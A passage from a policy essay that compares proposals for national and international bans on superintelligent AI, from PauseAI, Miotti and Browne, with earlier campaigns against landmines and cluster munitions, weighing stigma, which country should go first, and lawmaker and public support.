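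The companies' own warnings have not produced much stigma either. Miotti quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as calling his company "before anything else … a superintelligence research company", although Altman has repeatedly described superhuman AI as the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Campaigners could embarrass arms manufacturers with evidence of duds because the manufacturers had defended cluster munitions as reliable and lawful. It is harder to embarrass an AI company this way when its chief executive has already announced the danger.

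### National bans first

The proposals differ on which country should go first. PauseAI (2024) wants individual countries, above all the United States, to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, but does not expect any of them to keep up a pause alone for long. In an older text, PauseAI called a ban in the United States the urgent step and said China could join a treaty later. Miotti also starts with an American ban, while Browne starts with a British one.

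Other governments followed the American moratorium on landmine exports with their own, which offers some support for starting with a national ban. But the early national steps mainly persuaded states that had little to lose. A British ban on superintelligence might therefore persuade other middle-sized powers to follow without affecting the companies closest to building it. An American ban would matter far more, because it would stop most of the leading developers and give the United States a strong motive to seek the same from China.

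Campaigners have gathered considerable political support. According to Miotti, more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of the danger and called for binding limits. A group of Canadian members of parliament and senators wants their government to negotiate a ban (AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*). PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* cites polls in which almost 70 per cent of people favour a pause. But most Russians told Gallup they favoured a mine ban, and Russia never joined the treaty. Statements by lawmakers are a better sign than polls if they lead to bills.
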